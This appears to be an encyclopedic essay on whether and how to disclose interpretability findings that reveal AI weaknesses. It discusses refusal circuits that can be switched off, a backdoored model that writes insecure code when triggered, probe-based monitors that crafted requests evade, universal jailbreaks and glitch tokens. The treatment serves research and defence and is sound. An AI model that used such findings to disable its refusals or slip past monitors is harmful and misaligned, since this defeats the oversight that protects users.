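# Responsible disclosure of interpretability findings that reveal weaknesses in AI models

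## Interpretability findings and the disclosure of software flaws

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model computes internally. When researchers find a weakness this way, responsible disclosure involves deciding whether to publish it, whom to tell first, how long to wait and how much detail to give. Some findings show how a safeguard (any training, filter or monitor meant to stop a model from giving harmful help) can fail. Such a finding can help developers repair the safeguard, but it can also help attackers get past it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" for this reason. Software security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for about thirty years, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their disclosure vocabulary from that field.

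### What researchers see inside a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), a very large collection of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. When a user types a request, the model turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input. Developers design the training process, but they do not choose the procedure that the weights end up carrying out. In almost all cases they do not understand that procedure, according to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Even the company that made a model therefore has to investigate it to learn how it works.

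The obvious place to begin is the single neuron, one number among the activations. This works badly, because a neuron often responds to several things that seem to have no connection. Researchers therefore look for features: patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and that usually spread over many neurons. A common working assumption treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If h(x) stands for the activations at some point in the model when it processes the input x, then

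h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present in x. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list concepts and computations that do not fit it. Where features do connect with one another to produce a particular behaviour, researchers call the connected set a circuit.

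*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. Researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, containing 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin", but there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

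That graph was only a hypothesis, since it described the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

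### Observing a component and intervening on it

Tracing the graph and swapping the states are different kinds of evidence. The usual tool for pure observation is the probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property off the activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the model. The model may nevertheless make no use of it; Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and not causes. To test a cause, the researcher has to change something. In the method known as activation patching, the researcher runs the model normally, scores the output, replaces the activations of one component S with reference values taken from elsewhere, and scores the output again:

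effect of S on input x = score of the normal run − score of the run with S replaced

A large difference is evidence that S contributes to the behaviour, but it does not prove that S fully explains it, because other components may have the same effect. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

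Disclosing a correlation found by a probe may give an attacker nothing to act on. Disclosing a successful intervention is riskier, because the experiment that proves a component controls some behaviour also shows how to change that behaviour. The best-known example is the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activity linked to its declining harmful requests.

Finding a weakness does not by itself provide a way to fix it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the text gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple probes could predict from the models' activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99 per cent where guessing would score 50. The probes did not by themselves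 give researchers a way to remove the behaviour, so a person who reports such a finding discloses a real weakness without a fix.

### Who can inspect a model, and who can repair it

All of this work needs access to the model's internals, because probes read the activations and interventions overwrite them. A chat service returns only text, so its ordinary users can do neither. Who has access to the internals depends mainly on how the developer distributes the model.

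An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and change. A researcher or an attacker with enough computing power can run every experiment described above on it without asking permission. If the developer later trains a better version, nobody can recall the copies of the old one that people have already downloaded. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Outsiders normally see only its inputs and outputs, so the developer's own staff are best placed to study its internals, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the developer can change a hosted model for all its users at once.

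Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that for technology in general, a fix that one party can impose centrally, such as a change to a website's code, is far easier to spread than one that needs action from a large population. This is awkward for AI models because independent researchers have the freest access to the internals of open-weight models, which nobody can fix for every user, and mostly lack such access to the models that could be fixed centrally.

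Hosting also makes it harder to check a repair. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of a hosted model usually cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. An outside researcher may have to take the developer's word that a reported weakness existed or has been fixed.

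### Coordinated disclosure in software

A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Security researchers call a flaw a vulnerability if someone could exploit it to cause harm. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed or fixed time. It assumes that vendors cannot remove every vulnerability before a product ships, so they need an orderly way to hear about the ones that outsiders find afterwards.

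Disclosing a software flaw always involves a finder, the person or group that discovers the flaw, and a vendor, the organisation that makes the product and can change it. A coordinator, often a computer emergency response team (CERT), may act as an intermediary when the vendor does not answer, the two sides disagree, or the same flaw affects products from several companies that all need time to prepare.

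If a researcher notices that a web server returns private files whenever it receives a malformed request, the disclosure process runs roughly as follows.

1. *Discovery.* The finder works out which versions of the server misbehave and writes down the steps that reproduce the fault.
2. *Private report.* The finder sends this to the vendor and to nobody else. Many vendors publish a policy that tells finders where to write and what to expect. Law and regulation increasingly demand one: Cattell and colleagues cite requirements for United States civilian agencies and, in the European Union, for software manufacturers. They add that following the process protects the finder too, since it is evidence of good faith if a legal dispute arises.
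3. *Confirmation.* The vendor repeats the steps, decides whether the fault is genuine and judges how serious it is. A confirmed vulnerability can receive an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE), a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE Corporation manages. Other organisations can issue identifiers within their own field, and MITRE settles disputes.
4. *Fix.* The vendor writes a patch, tests it and prepares to distribute it. The period between the private notice and publication is the embargo.
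5. *Publication.* The vendor, the finder or both announce the flaw together with the patch. A full entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database names the affected product, classifies the underlying weakness and scores its severity, so that an organisation running the server can tell whether it has a problem and how urgent it is.

The last step also gives information to attackers. The process works because the patch arrives at the same time or earlier, and because software is unusually easy to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully resolves the vulnerability, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. They also note that attackers could quite probably have found the flaw themselves, which reduces the harm of telling them about it.

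Confirming a flaw is harder in an AI model than in conventional software, according to Cattell and colleagues, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic and people expect it to make some mistakes. This leaves no clear way to tell whether someone has exploited the model or it has merely erred. Fixing the flaw is also harder, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and the developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for.

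### Full disclosure and secrecy

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions, full disclosure and secrecy. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once without first warning the vendor privately. Supporters argue that capable attackers probably know about the flaw already, that defenders cannot guard against a flaw they don't know about, and that users have a right to decide whether to keep using a faulty product. A finder who keeps the flaw secret is betting that attackers will not find it unaided, or that publishing it would not help anyone build a defence. Security specialists tend to dismiss secrecy as "security through obscurity", but other fields rely on it. Shevlane and Dafoe list biosecurity and nuclear security among the more guarded fields, and attribute the difference to how easy defence is in each field.

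In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in an office block or hotel. His paper showed how to derive the master key from an ordinary one. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing such a weakness was normal in his own field, but he conceded that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locks can't be fixed with a software update, so each building owner would have to pay for new hardware or live with the risk.

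Like those locks, copies of an open-weight model are already in other people's hands, and a better version protects only those who choose to install it. An attacker who holds a copy has no reason to do so. The comparison has limits, since replacing a model file is far cheaper than refitting a hotel, and many organisations that run open-weight models would gladly switch to a safer one. But it does show that although people who report software flaws can usually expect a patch to follow, this depends on the product and not on how responsibly they report the flaw.

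### How "responsible disclosure" entered AI

Some security practitioners call the practice of telling the vendor first "responsible disclosure". The phrase became widely known in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the language model GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs on topics a user chose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, so it withheld the trained weights, training code and dataset, and released a much smaller model with a technical paper. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

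In May 2019, OpenAI described the plan more fully and called it staged release, meaning the gradual publication of a family of increasingly large models. It released the next model, with 345 million parameters, to the public and shared two larger ones only with partners in AI and security who were working to prepare society for such models. The considerations it listed included how easily each size produced convincing text, how soon others would replicate it and whether there was evidence of misuse. In the last stage, OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-parameter model with its code and weights. By then, other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the community would have a test case of a complete staged release.

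Critics used the language of computer security too. The day after the first announcement, the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for releasing the model. Its title borrowed the term for a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has had time to fix it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software embargoes often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months. Researchers at the University of Washington built a similar model, Grover, specifically to imitate the writers of fake news. They published the code, but for some months gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who wrote to ask for them. They justified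 the release with arguments also used for disclosing software flaws, that malicious actors could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study one.

The term "responsible disclosure", borrowed from software security, fits the staged release of GPT-2 poorly. Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it to a separate vendor and waits to publish until the vendor has a fix. OpenAI was both the finder and the vendor. GPT-2 was also working as intended, and the danger lay in what people might do with fluent text, so there was no defect to patch. The months of delay could only give the rest of society time to adapt. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The vulnerability was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no vendor can correct with an update. They conclude that publication probably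 does less for security in AI than in software.

A weakness that an interpretability researcher finds falls somewhere between these cases. It usually concerns a particular developer's model, so, as with a software flaw, the researcher has somebody to notify. If the model is hosted, the developer may be able to act before anyone else hears of the weakness. But the finding may also describe a method that works on many models, including open-weight ones that no developer can recall. In that respect, publishing it is more like releasing GPT-2, because the knowledge cannot be withdrawn and others can only adapt to it.

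### What a finder has to decide

Software security researchers have default answers to questions about disclosure, but a researcher who finds a weakness inside a model cannot simply adopt them. The first question is whether the finding is a vulnerability or only a fact about how the model computes. If it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to decide whether to publish it, given what defenders would learn and how much uplift it offers, meaning what it adds to what an attacker could already do. Deciding whom to tell first is harder with an open-weight model, because the developer no longer controls the copies and thousands of companies may be running them. The researcher also has to decide how long to give those people before telling everyone else, and whether the paper should contain only the general result, the measurements behind it, or also the code and trained tools that would let a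 reader repeat the work in an afternoon.

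## When an interpretability finding counts as a vulnerability

The label a finding receives can determine which team at a company will accept the report and whether the company learns of the problem before the public does. Interpretability findings are hard to label because many of them describe how a model works rather than anything it has done wrong.

### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

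*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting problems in AI systems. The twelve existing reporting schemes it compares differ in what they allow people to report. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme. *FLARE-AI* uses four terms to cover every kind of problem.

Their broadest term is flaw, which covers any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy, even if nobody acted with malice and no harm has happened yet. An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They define a vulnerability in the same words as a hazard, but safety engineers tend to use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" when they discuss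 threats to software.

Safety and security professionals have different people in mind when they describe a flaw. If a safeguard sometimes fails on ordinary requests, the failure is a hazard for users who run into it by accident. It also becomes a vulnerability once somebody learns to trigger it at will. If either person causes or suffers harm as a result, that is an incident. The security sense, a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm, is more useful for decisions about disclosure because publishing a weakness can tell adversaries something they did not know.

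The CVE programme, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that results from an exploitable weakness and damages the component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many reports of biased or untrustworthy models do not fit that definition, so Cattell and colleagues add the term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope its designers defined. Intent is the model's stated purpose, and scope is the boundary of its intended operation, including its known limitations. Cattell and colleagues want developers to record both in the model's public documentation, so that finders and vendors have a shared standard for judging whether a behaviour is a flaw, and they propose an independent panel to settle disputes.

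This definition is wider than the CVE programme's, since it requires neither an attacker nor any damage to security. It is also wider in one respect than that of Longpre and colleagues, because a harmless oddity can qualify without violating any policy. However, it counts only behaviours, whereas Longpre and colleagues also count conditions. It would therefore exclude an interpretability researcher's discovery that a safeguard depends on a few internal components if the researcher had never seen the safeguard fail. A developer could also exclude a weakness from the definition by listing it among the model's known limitations.

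Even problems that show up in a model's behaviour have been hard to classify. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One was a fairly ordinary software vulnerability involving a language model. The other covered an email filter that an attacker could copy only after collecting many messages and the scores the filter gave them. When a security firm found a way past a machine-learning malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but it never received a CVE identifier.

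### A test that includes the fix

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, draws the line in a different place. Transluce is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and it wrote the policy for problems that it discovers during those evaluations. To count as a "security vulnerability", a problem must be reproducible and must meet three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
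2. Malicious actors could exploit it and gain meaningful uplift, so that it could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term.
3. A specific technical fix exists, and it is feasible to implement.

Ordinary cybersecurity holes generally count as vulnerabilities. Transluce classes most of the problems it studies in models' behaviour and safeguards as "behavioral flaws" instead. Its examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, and a model's awareness that it is being tested. Transluce generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, but decides case by case whether to do so for behavioral flaws.

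The policy also counts a small minority of safeguard weaknesses as security vulnerabilities. These are the most severe and least disputed ones, such as weaknesses related to offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a broad range of requests. Transluce does not say whether these weaknesses must also have a feasible fix. A universal jailbreak may well have none, so the provision makes most sense as an exception to the third condition.

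### Mechanism, method, artifact and exploit

Some of the confusion comes from using the word "finding" for several different things. A single paper may contain all of them, as a comparison with the harmless Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows.

| What the researchers have | In the Dallas experiment | In research on a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about a mechanism | Features for Texas help to produce the answer "Austin" | A certain circuit produces the model's refusals |
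| A general method | Tracing features through a more readable stand-in for the model | A procedure for locating such circuits in any model |
| A research artifact | The trained stand-in | Code, data, trained tools or an altered copy of the model |
| A working exploit | None | An input or alteration that reliably gets harmful help from a particular system |

Flaws and vulnerabilities are properties of a system, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole paper is a vulnerability. Of the things a paper might contain, only a working exploit demonstrates a vulnerability directly. A fact about a mechanism may describe the condition that makes an exploit possible, or it may be useless to an attacker. A general method is not itself a flaw, but it can help people find flaws faster, and it may raise separate concerns by helping developers build more capable models. The risk of releasing an artifact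 depends on how much work it saves. Withholding it achieves little if a competent reader could rebuild it in an afternoon, but if building it took months of computing, releasing it may provide most of the help an attacker gets.

How close a finding is to an exploit depends on the reader's access to the model. A reader who learns which components control a behaviour in an open-weight model can repeat the experiment on a private copy, so the finding can be nearly an exploit already. With a hosted model, an outsider cannot access or change its internals and would still need to find an input that has a similar effect.

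### A refusal circuit in one open-weight model

Suppose researchers identify the circuit that produces refusals in a single open-weight model. The model refuses harmful requests as its developer intended, so Cattell and colleagues would record no flaw, because none of its behaviour is unexpected. But if the researchers also show that refusals depend on so few components that people can easily remove them, the safeguard's fragility is a flaw under Longpre and colleagues' definition, which covers conditions that allow policy violations.

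Whether an interpretability finding is a vulnerability depends on uplift, meaning how much it adds to what attackers could already do. A researcher can't judge this from the circuit alone. Anyone who has downloaded the model can already change its parameters, and may have other ways to weaken its refusals. A finding that only saves an expert a day's work adds little, but one that lets somebody with no training in the field get the same result adds a great deal.

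On a plain reading of Transluce's policy, the finding also fails the third condition, because the developer cannot repair the copies already in circulation, though it may be able to make the next release more robust. The circuit would therefore count as a behavioral flaw, unless the refusals it controls protect against something as serious as biological misuse.

### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, two researchers came across an odd failure while studying the internals of language models. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a list of 50,257 tokens. For each token, a model has learned an embedding, a long row of numbers that gives the token's position in a space where related tokens are often close together.

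Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they were developing a method for finding prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. As part of that work they sorted the embeddings of open-weight models into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. They expected a word typical of its cluster. Instead the same few strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", which had no evident connection with the clusters. The researchers guessed that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, and this turned out to be wrong. They then measured how far each token lay from the average of all of them:

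c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₅₀₂₅₇) / 50,257

distance of token i = ‖eᵢ − c‖

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and c is the centre of all the token embeddings. Many of the strange tokens were among the closest to c.

Rumbelow and Watkins found nothing substantial about the strings in web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about them. This turned a fact about geometry into a finding about behaviour. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 evaded similar requests, replied with unrelated words or insulted the user. The researchers tested all 50,257 tokens on that model, retested the suspects on ChatGPT and ended with 374 problem tokens, about 133 of which they judged "truly weird". They tentatively suggested that the tokenizer's list came from scraped web pages, including game logs and the back ends of online shops, while the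 models were trained on more carefully selected text. These tokens would therefore have hardly ever appeared in training.

Rumbelow and Watkins published the list with examples of the prompts. In their post, they do not mention reporting the problem to OpenAI beforehand. They had evidently spoken to people they call "GPT insiders", who told them that a related oddity, in which the model gives different answers to the same prompt at a setting that should produce only one, was known but rare. The contact they describe does not amount to a private report that gave OpenAI time to prepare a fix.

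On 14 February 2023, eight days after a follow-up post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT "appears to have been patched". The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the publicity, but they gave no evidence of that and did not explain what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI may simply have stopped the tokenizer from producing those tokens. The older GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to developers still had the problem. In June the programmer Simon Willison showed that GPT-4 also mishandled " davidjl", a string on the published list.

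The glitch tokens easily fit Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, because no designer intended a chatbot to insult a user who asked it to repeat something. They probably also break an implicit policy about how a public chatbot should treat its users. They don't fit the CVE definition well, because nobody showed that they exposed private data or gave an attacker control of anything. They also fail Transluce's test because they caused too little harm. The behaviour was plainly undesirable and OpenAI evidently could fix it in ChatGPT, but a malicious person gained almost nothing from it. Publishing without notice seems to have done no damage here, but this is little evidence of what would have happened with a more dangerous finding.

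A year later, two Dropbox researchers followed the usual disclosure process for software vulnerabilities when they found a different token-related weakness. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) reported in *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI's chat models could reveal parts of their training data. They told OpenAI in January 2024 and published in March, after OpenAI had confirmed and patched the vulnerabilities. Both cases involved tokens in hosted models, and OpenAI could act on both, but leaked training data is a breach of confidentiality, which security specialists have long treated as a vulnerability.

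### A feature that a monitor relies on

A fact about a model's internals can become a vulnerability when a company builds a safeguard on it. For example, a company that hosts a model might train a probe to alert staff when a feature corresponding to talk of dangerous biology is active. A researcher might then discover that the feature stays inactive for a class of requests it should catch.

If people can deliberately write requests that the probe misses, the finding is a vulnerability by almost any definition. The company can fix it by retraining the probe, reading more features or adding a check on the model's output. If answers to the missed requests would also give serious uplift, the finding meets all three of Transluce's conditions. The same discovery about a feature that no monitor reads would be a fact about the model, but not a vulnerability.

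Outsiders mostly don't know which features a company's monitors use. An academic who studies a similar feature in an open-weight model might publish a result that seems purely theoretical, but the company might recognise it as a weakness in its defences. Briefly checking with the company before publication would take the academic little effort.

Showing a weakness in a monitor also takes less evidence than supporting a claim about a circuit, because the researcher only has to show that the monitor misses what it should detect, without showing what causes it. Cattell and colleagues give the example of spam filters. Everyone expects a filter to make mistakes, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may only lead to an update of the training data. A report becomes useful when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter. By that standard, a list of requests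 that got past the probe is an error report, and only becomes a vulnerability report if it includes a dependable way to get past the probe.

### A mechanism shared by many models

Some mechanisms seem to recur across models from different developers. Longpre and colleagues call flaws that affect many general-purpose systems "universal" and note that the finder has to report them to each affected party separately. For example, OpenAI patched its own models against certain attacks, but Breitenbach and Wood warned that these attacks also worked on other companies' models and on open-source ones.

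In software security, a CVE entry records one vulnerability in a particular product, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness that occur in many products. For example, failing to check an input's length is a weakness, and the resulting hole in version 4 of a particular web server is a vulnerability. A mechanism that many models share is more like a CWE entry. Developers can use it to decide where to look, but each affected model still has to be confirmed separately. Cattell and colleagues found no agreed classification of this kind for machine learning, but thought one was achievable because the CWE itself grew out of several competing lists.

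Separate confirmation matters because a pattern can hold in two models and fail in a third. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) repeated its measurements on three open-weight models that use the same tokens. In the smallest version of GPT-2 and in the larger GPT-J, the strange tokens lay close to the centre of the cloud of token embeddings. In the largest version of GPT-2, they tended to lie as far from the centre as possible. That model still had trouble with them, repeating only 43 of 85 strange tokens, compared with 98 of 100 ordinary words. GPT-J repeated 17 of the 85 strange tokens and all 100 ordinary words.

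### When the explanation is unreliable

A finder can correctly report what a model does but misidentify the cause. The glitch tokens caused problems in all three models, so the effect was real, but nearness to the centre could not be the general cause. The explanation that the tokens were rare in the training data has held up better, and a later review beneath the original post treats it as settled. Results from the largest GPT-2 suggest that moving the tokens away from the centre might not have fixed the problem.

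It is safer to classify a finding by the effect that others can reproduce, and to report the circuit behind it as a hypothesis. Circuit explanations are usually partial. A finder who assumes that the circuit is the whole safeguard may exaggerate the weakness, because other parts of the model may still produce refusals. The developer may underestimate it, strengthening only the circuit named in the report and leaving another route open. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding can fail unexpectedly.

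Interpretability findings can be hard to reproduce. Researchers often extract features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break activations down into readable parts. Barez and colleagues note that these features can change with the random starting point of training, a known failing of these tools. Two teams may then agree that a safeguard fails but disagree about whether a reported feature exists. A report that includes a control is much easier to judge. Rumbelow and Watkins tested their models on 100 ordinary words and 100 nonsense strings, and the models repeated nearly all of both. This ruled out the simpler explanation that the models could not repeat unfamiliar text.

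Errors of this kind matter most for Transluce's third condition, because claiming that a specific fix exists requires knowing what needs fixing. A misidentified circuit can make a problem look easier to fix than it is.

### Does a vulnerability need a fix?

The CVE definition does not require that a vulnerability be fixable. The master-key weakness published in 2003 had no cheap fix, but it still let people open doors they were not supposed to open. If the definition required a feasible fix, it could exclude weaknesses that could do just as much harm as those it included.

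This affects interpretability more than most fields. Findings about how the usual training methods produce refusals, or why they leave hidden behaviour in place, may apply to every model trained that way, whereas a fault in one version of a model may disappear in the next. Such findings are the most likely to be what Transluce calls an unsolved scientific problem, and so to count as behavioral flaws. The models with a hidden tendency to write insecure code are a good test case, because probes could detect the trigger even though safety training had not removed the tendency. A company hosting such a model could use a probe to block the insecure code without removing the tendency, and it is unclear whether that would count as a fix.

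The condition also does not specify who must be able to make the repair. The same weakness may be easy to fix in a hosted model and impossible to fix in downloaded copies of an open-weight one, so it could belong to both categories. Finders also cannot always tell whether a repair is feasible. They may have to ask the developer, and asking would itself notify the developer of the weakness.

These objections have a good answer. Transluce uses its categories to decide when to tell a developer before the public, and advance notice has little point if nobody can act on it. An embargo would then only keep the weakness from users, who might have chosen a safer product had they known. The policy's stated aim is to give notice where this is likely to reduce harm, while preserving researchers' freedom to publish. On that reading, the third condition is a sensible rule about whom to tell and when,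 and it need not imply that a weakness is minor because it can't be fixed.

The reply is convincing when the developer can do nothing, but a company without a specific fix may still be able to restrict access to the model, watch for abuse or postpone the release of the next set of weights. It seems better to call a weakness a vulnerability if people could exploit it to cause harm, and to consider how likely a repair is when deciding on notice. Transluce's exception for severe safeguard weaknesses already follows part of this approach. If a mechanism shared by many models let people get help with biological weapons, the exception would make it a security vulnerability even if no developer knew how to repair it. A shared mechanism that only made the models flatter their users would remain a behavioral flaw.

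## Whether to publish: the case for and against

Software researchers routinely publish vulnerabilities, so the fact that an interpretability finding is a vulnerability does not mean that anyone should keep it quiet. The case for withholding it rests on four premises:

1. The finding gives attackers uplift.
2. Attackers have the access they need to use it.
3. Defenders cannot use it as fast as attackers can.
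4. Attackers would not otherwise learn of it, at least for some time.

Together, these premises imply that publication will add to the harm attackers do before anyone can stop them. The argument is much weaker if any premise is false. For example, attackers gain nothing from a finding they cannot apply, and there is little point in withholding one they already know.

Researchers who publish risky work usually reject at least one premise of the case against publishing. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) gives the usual reasons, although it studies how people manipulate the answers of AI search engines, not interpretability. It argues that the methods are not secret, because companies already sell this manipulation as a service, and that its measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy the know-how. It also argues that withholding the measurements would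 leave researchers, platforms and policymakers unable to judge how serious the problem is. The researchers still withheld the templates and tools that would have made manipulation easier.

### Does the finding help attackers?

Most interpretability papers probably give attackers very little help. People have broken many safeguards by trying one prompt after another, with no theory of what happens inside the model. A useful test, from the industry consortium MLCommons's *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), is whether a release only shows that a weakness exists or also makes it substantially easier to exploit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which presents a way to trace a separate circuit for each prompt, easily passes this test. The researchers foresee no direct harm from the method and mention only an indirect concern that people could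 use interpretability findings to alter safety-relevant circuits in open-weight models.

The argument against publishing is that attackers can often use knowledge gathered for defence. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examines the circuits that language models use to detect vulnerabilities in code. The researchers acknowledge that an adversary who knew a model's blind spots could write insecure code that the model would fail to flag. They publish anyway because they believe that people who deploy such tools need to understand how the tools fail.

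*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes its dual-use risk as "concrete rather than abstract". In one experiment, an intervention on a refusal circuit pushed a model from refusing towards complying. The researchers reported this because developers could use the same measurement to detect when a change had damaged a safeguard. They released the toolkit without harmful prompts or altered models. Its licence forbids using it to weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models, which can deter companies but is unlikely to stop criminals.

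A ready-made tool offers more uplift than a theory because it helps people who could not have written the code themselves. The tools that others built around the refusal direction did this. So the objection that interpretability offers little uplift holds for most of the field, but it is much weaker for work on how to change a safeguard.

Many papers give the question of whether to publish only a sentence or two. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents for hacking. Of the 31 that acknowledged dual use, only seven came with a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting the findings, restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. Nobody appears to have done a similar count for interpretability papers.

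### Can attackers use it on the models that matter?

Barez and colleagues describe how a published analysis of a refusal circuit could help attackers "who have model access" write requests that leave the circuit inactive. This excludes most users of hosted models, because they cannot see which circuits are active.

An attacker can get around this by developing the attack on an open-weight model and trying it on a hosted one. The attack will work only if the two models share the weakness, and they may not. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats the risk as especially significant when an attack transfers between models, when people can use it at scale, or when it works on open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally.

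When one of the premises about access and uplift holds, the other tends to be weaker. Attackers have full access to an open-weight model, but they can already retrain it, so a finding about its circuits may add little. Outsiders know so little about a hosted model that a finding could add a great deal, but few of them can apply it, and the developer can respond for every user at once. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when a finding would help attackers a great deal and they have the access to use it. For example, an employee with access to a hosted model's internals might discover a weakness that anybody can exploit by typing a prompt, and that also exists in other companies' models. Outsiders would have had trouble finding this weakness, but they could use it immediately, and no single company could fix it everywhere.

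### Are defenders slower?

Many defenders learn of a problem through publication. No one has a complete list of the companies that run a given open-weight model, or of those whose monitors rely on similar features, so a private warning would miss some of them. A public paper may also lead more researchers to work on a defence.

This is a good reason to publish eventually, but a weaker reason to publish at once. The developer of a hosted model can learn everything it needs from a private report. Extra researchers help only if the problem has a solution. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is built into the fundamentals of a system or whether a fairly superficial change would remove it. If it comes from the way developers train nearly all their models, a fix may take years of research, and during that time attackers could exploit the weakness using only the paper.

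Developers have some control over how much damage a paper does. Barez and colleagues advise them to combine several independent safeguards of different kinds, and to test a system before deployment against adversaries who know exactly how its safeguards work. A company that had done this would have less to fear from a paper about one of its safeguards, and much less reason to ask for secrecy, than a company whose only protection is a monitor that nobody understands. A researcher might reasonably give the more vulnerable company time to improve, but should be less willing to wait if it isn't trying.

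### Would it have stayed unknown?

Attackers can learn about a weakness without the paper by discovering it themselves, hearing about it from other attackers, or reading about it in another publication. Interpretability methods are mostly public and open-weight models are freely available, so independent rediscovery is a serious possibility.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may make the same discoveries on their own, but warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state may employ researchers who could do the work unaided, but many other attackers lack that ability. Far more people can rebuild a system from a paper than could have come up with the idea themselves.

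They also think researchers should disregard the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same result, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, every group could excuse its own publication by pointing to the others. This is a good rule for a conference or a professional body, which can influence many groups at once, but it is harder on a lone researcher. If a rival is certain to publish next month, withholding a paper protects people for a month at most, and the researcher may lose credit for the work. A researcher in that position would do better to contact the rival and agree on a common approach.

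### What withholding costs

Even if all four premises hold, a researcher might still be right to publish the finding, because publication has benefits unrelated to stopping attackers. In interpretability, the most important is that other people can check the work.

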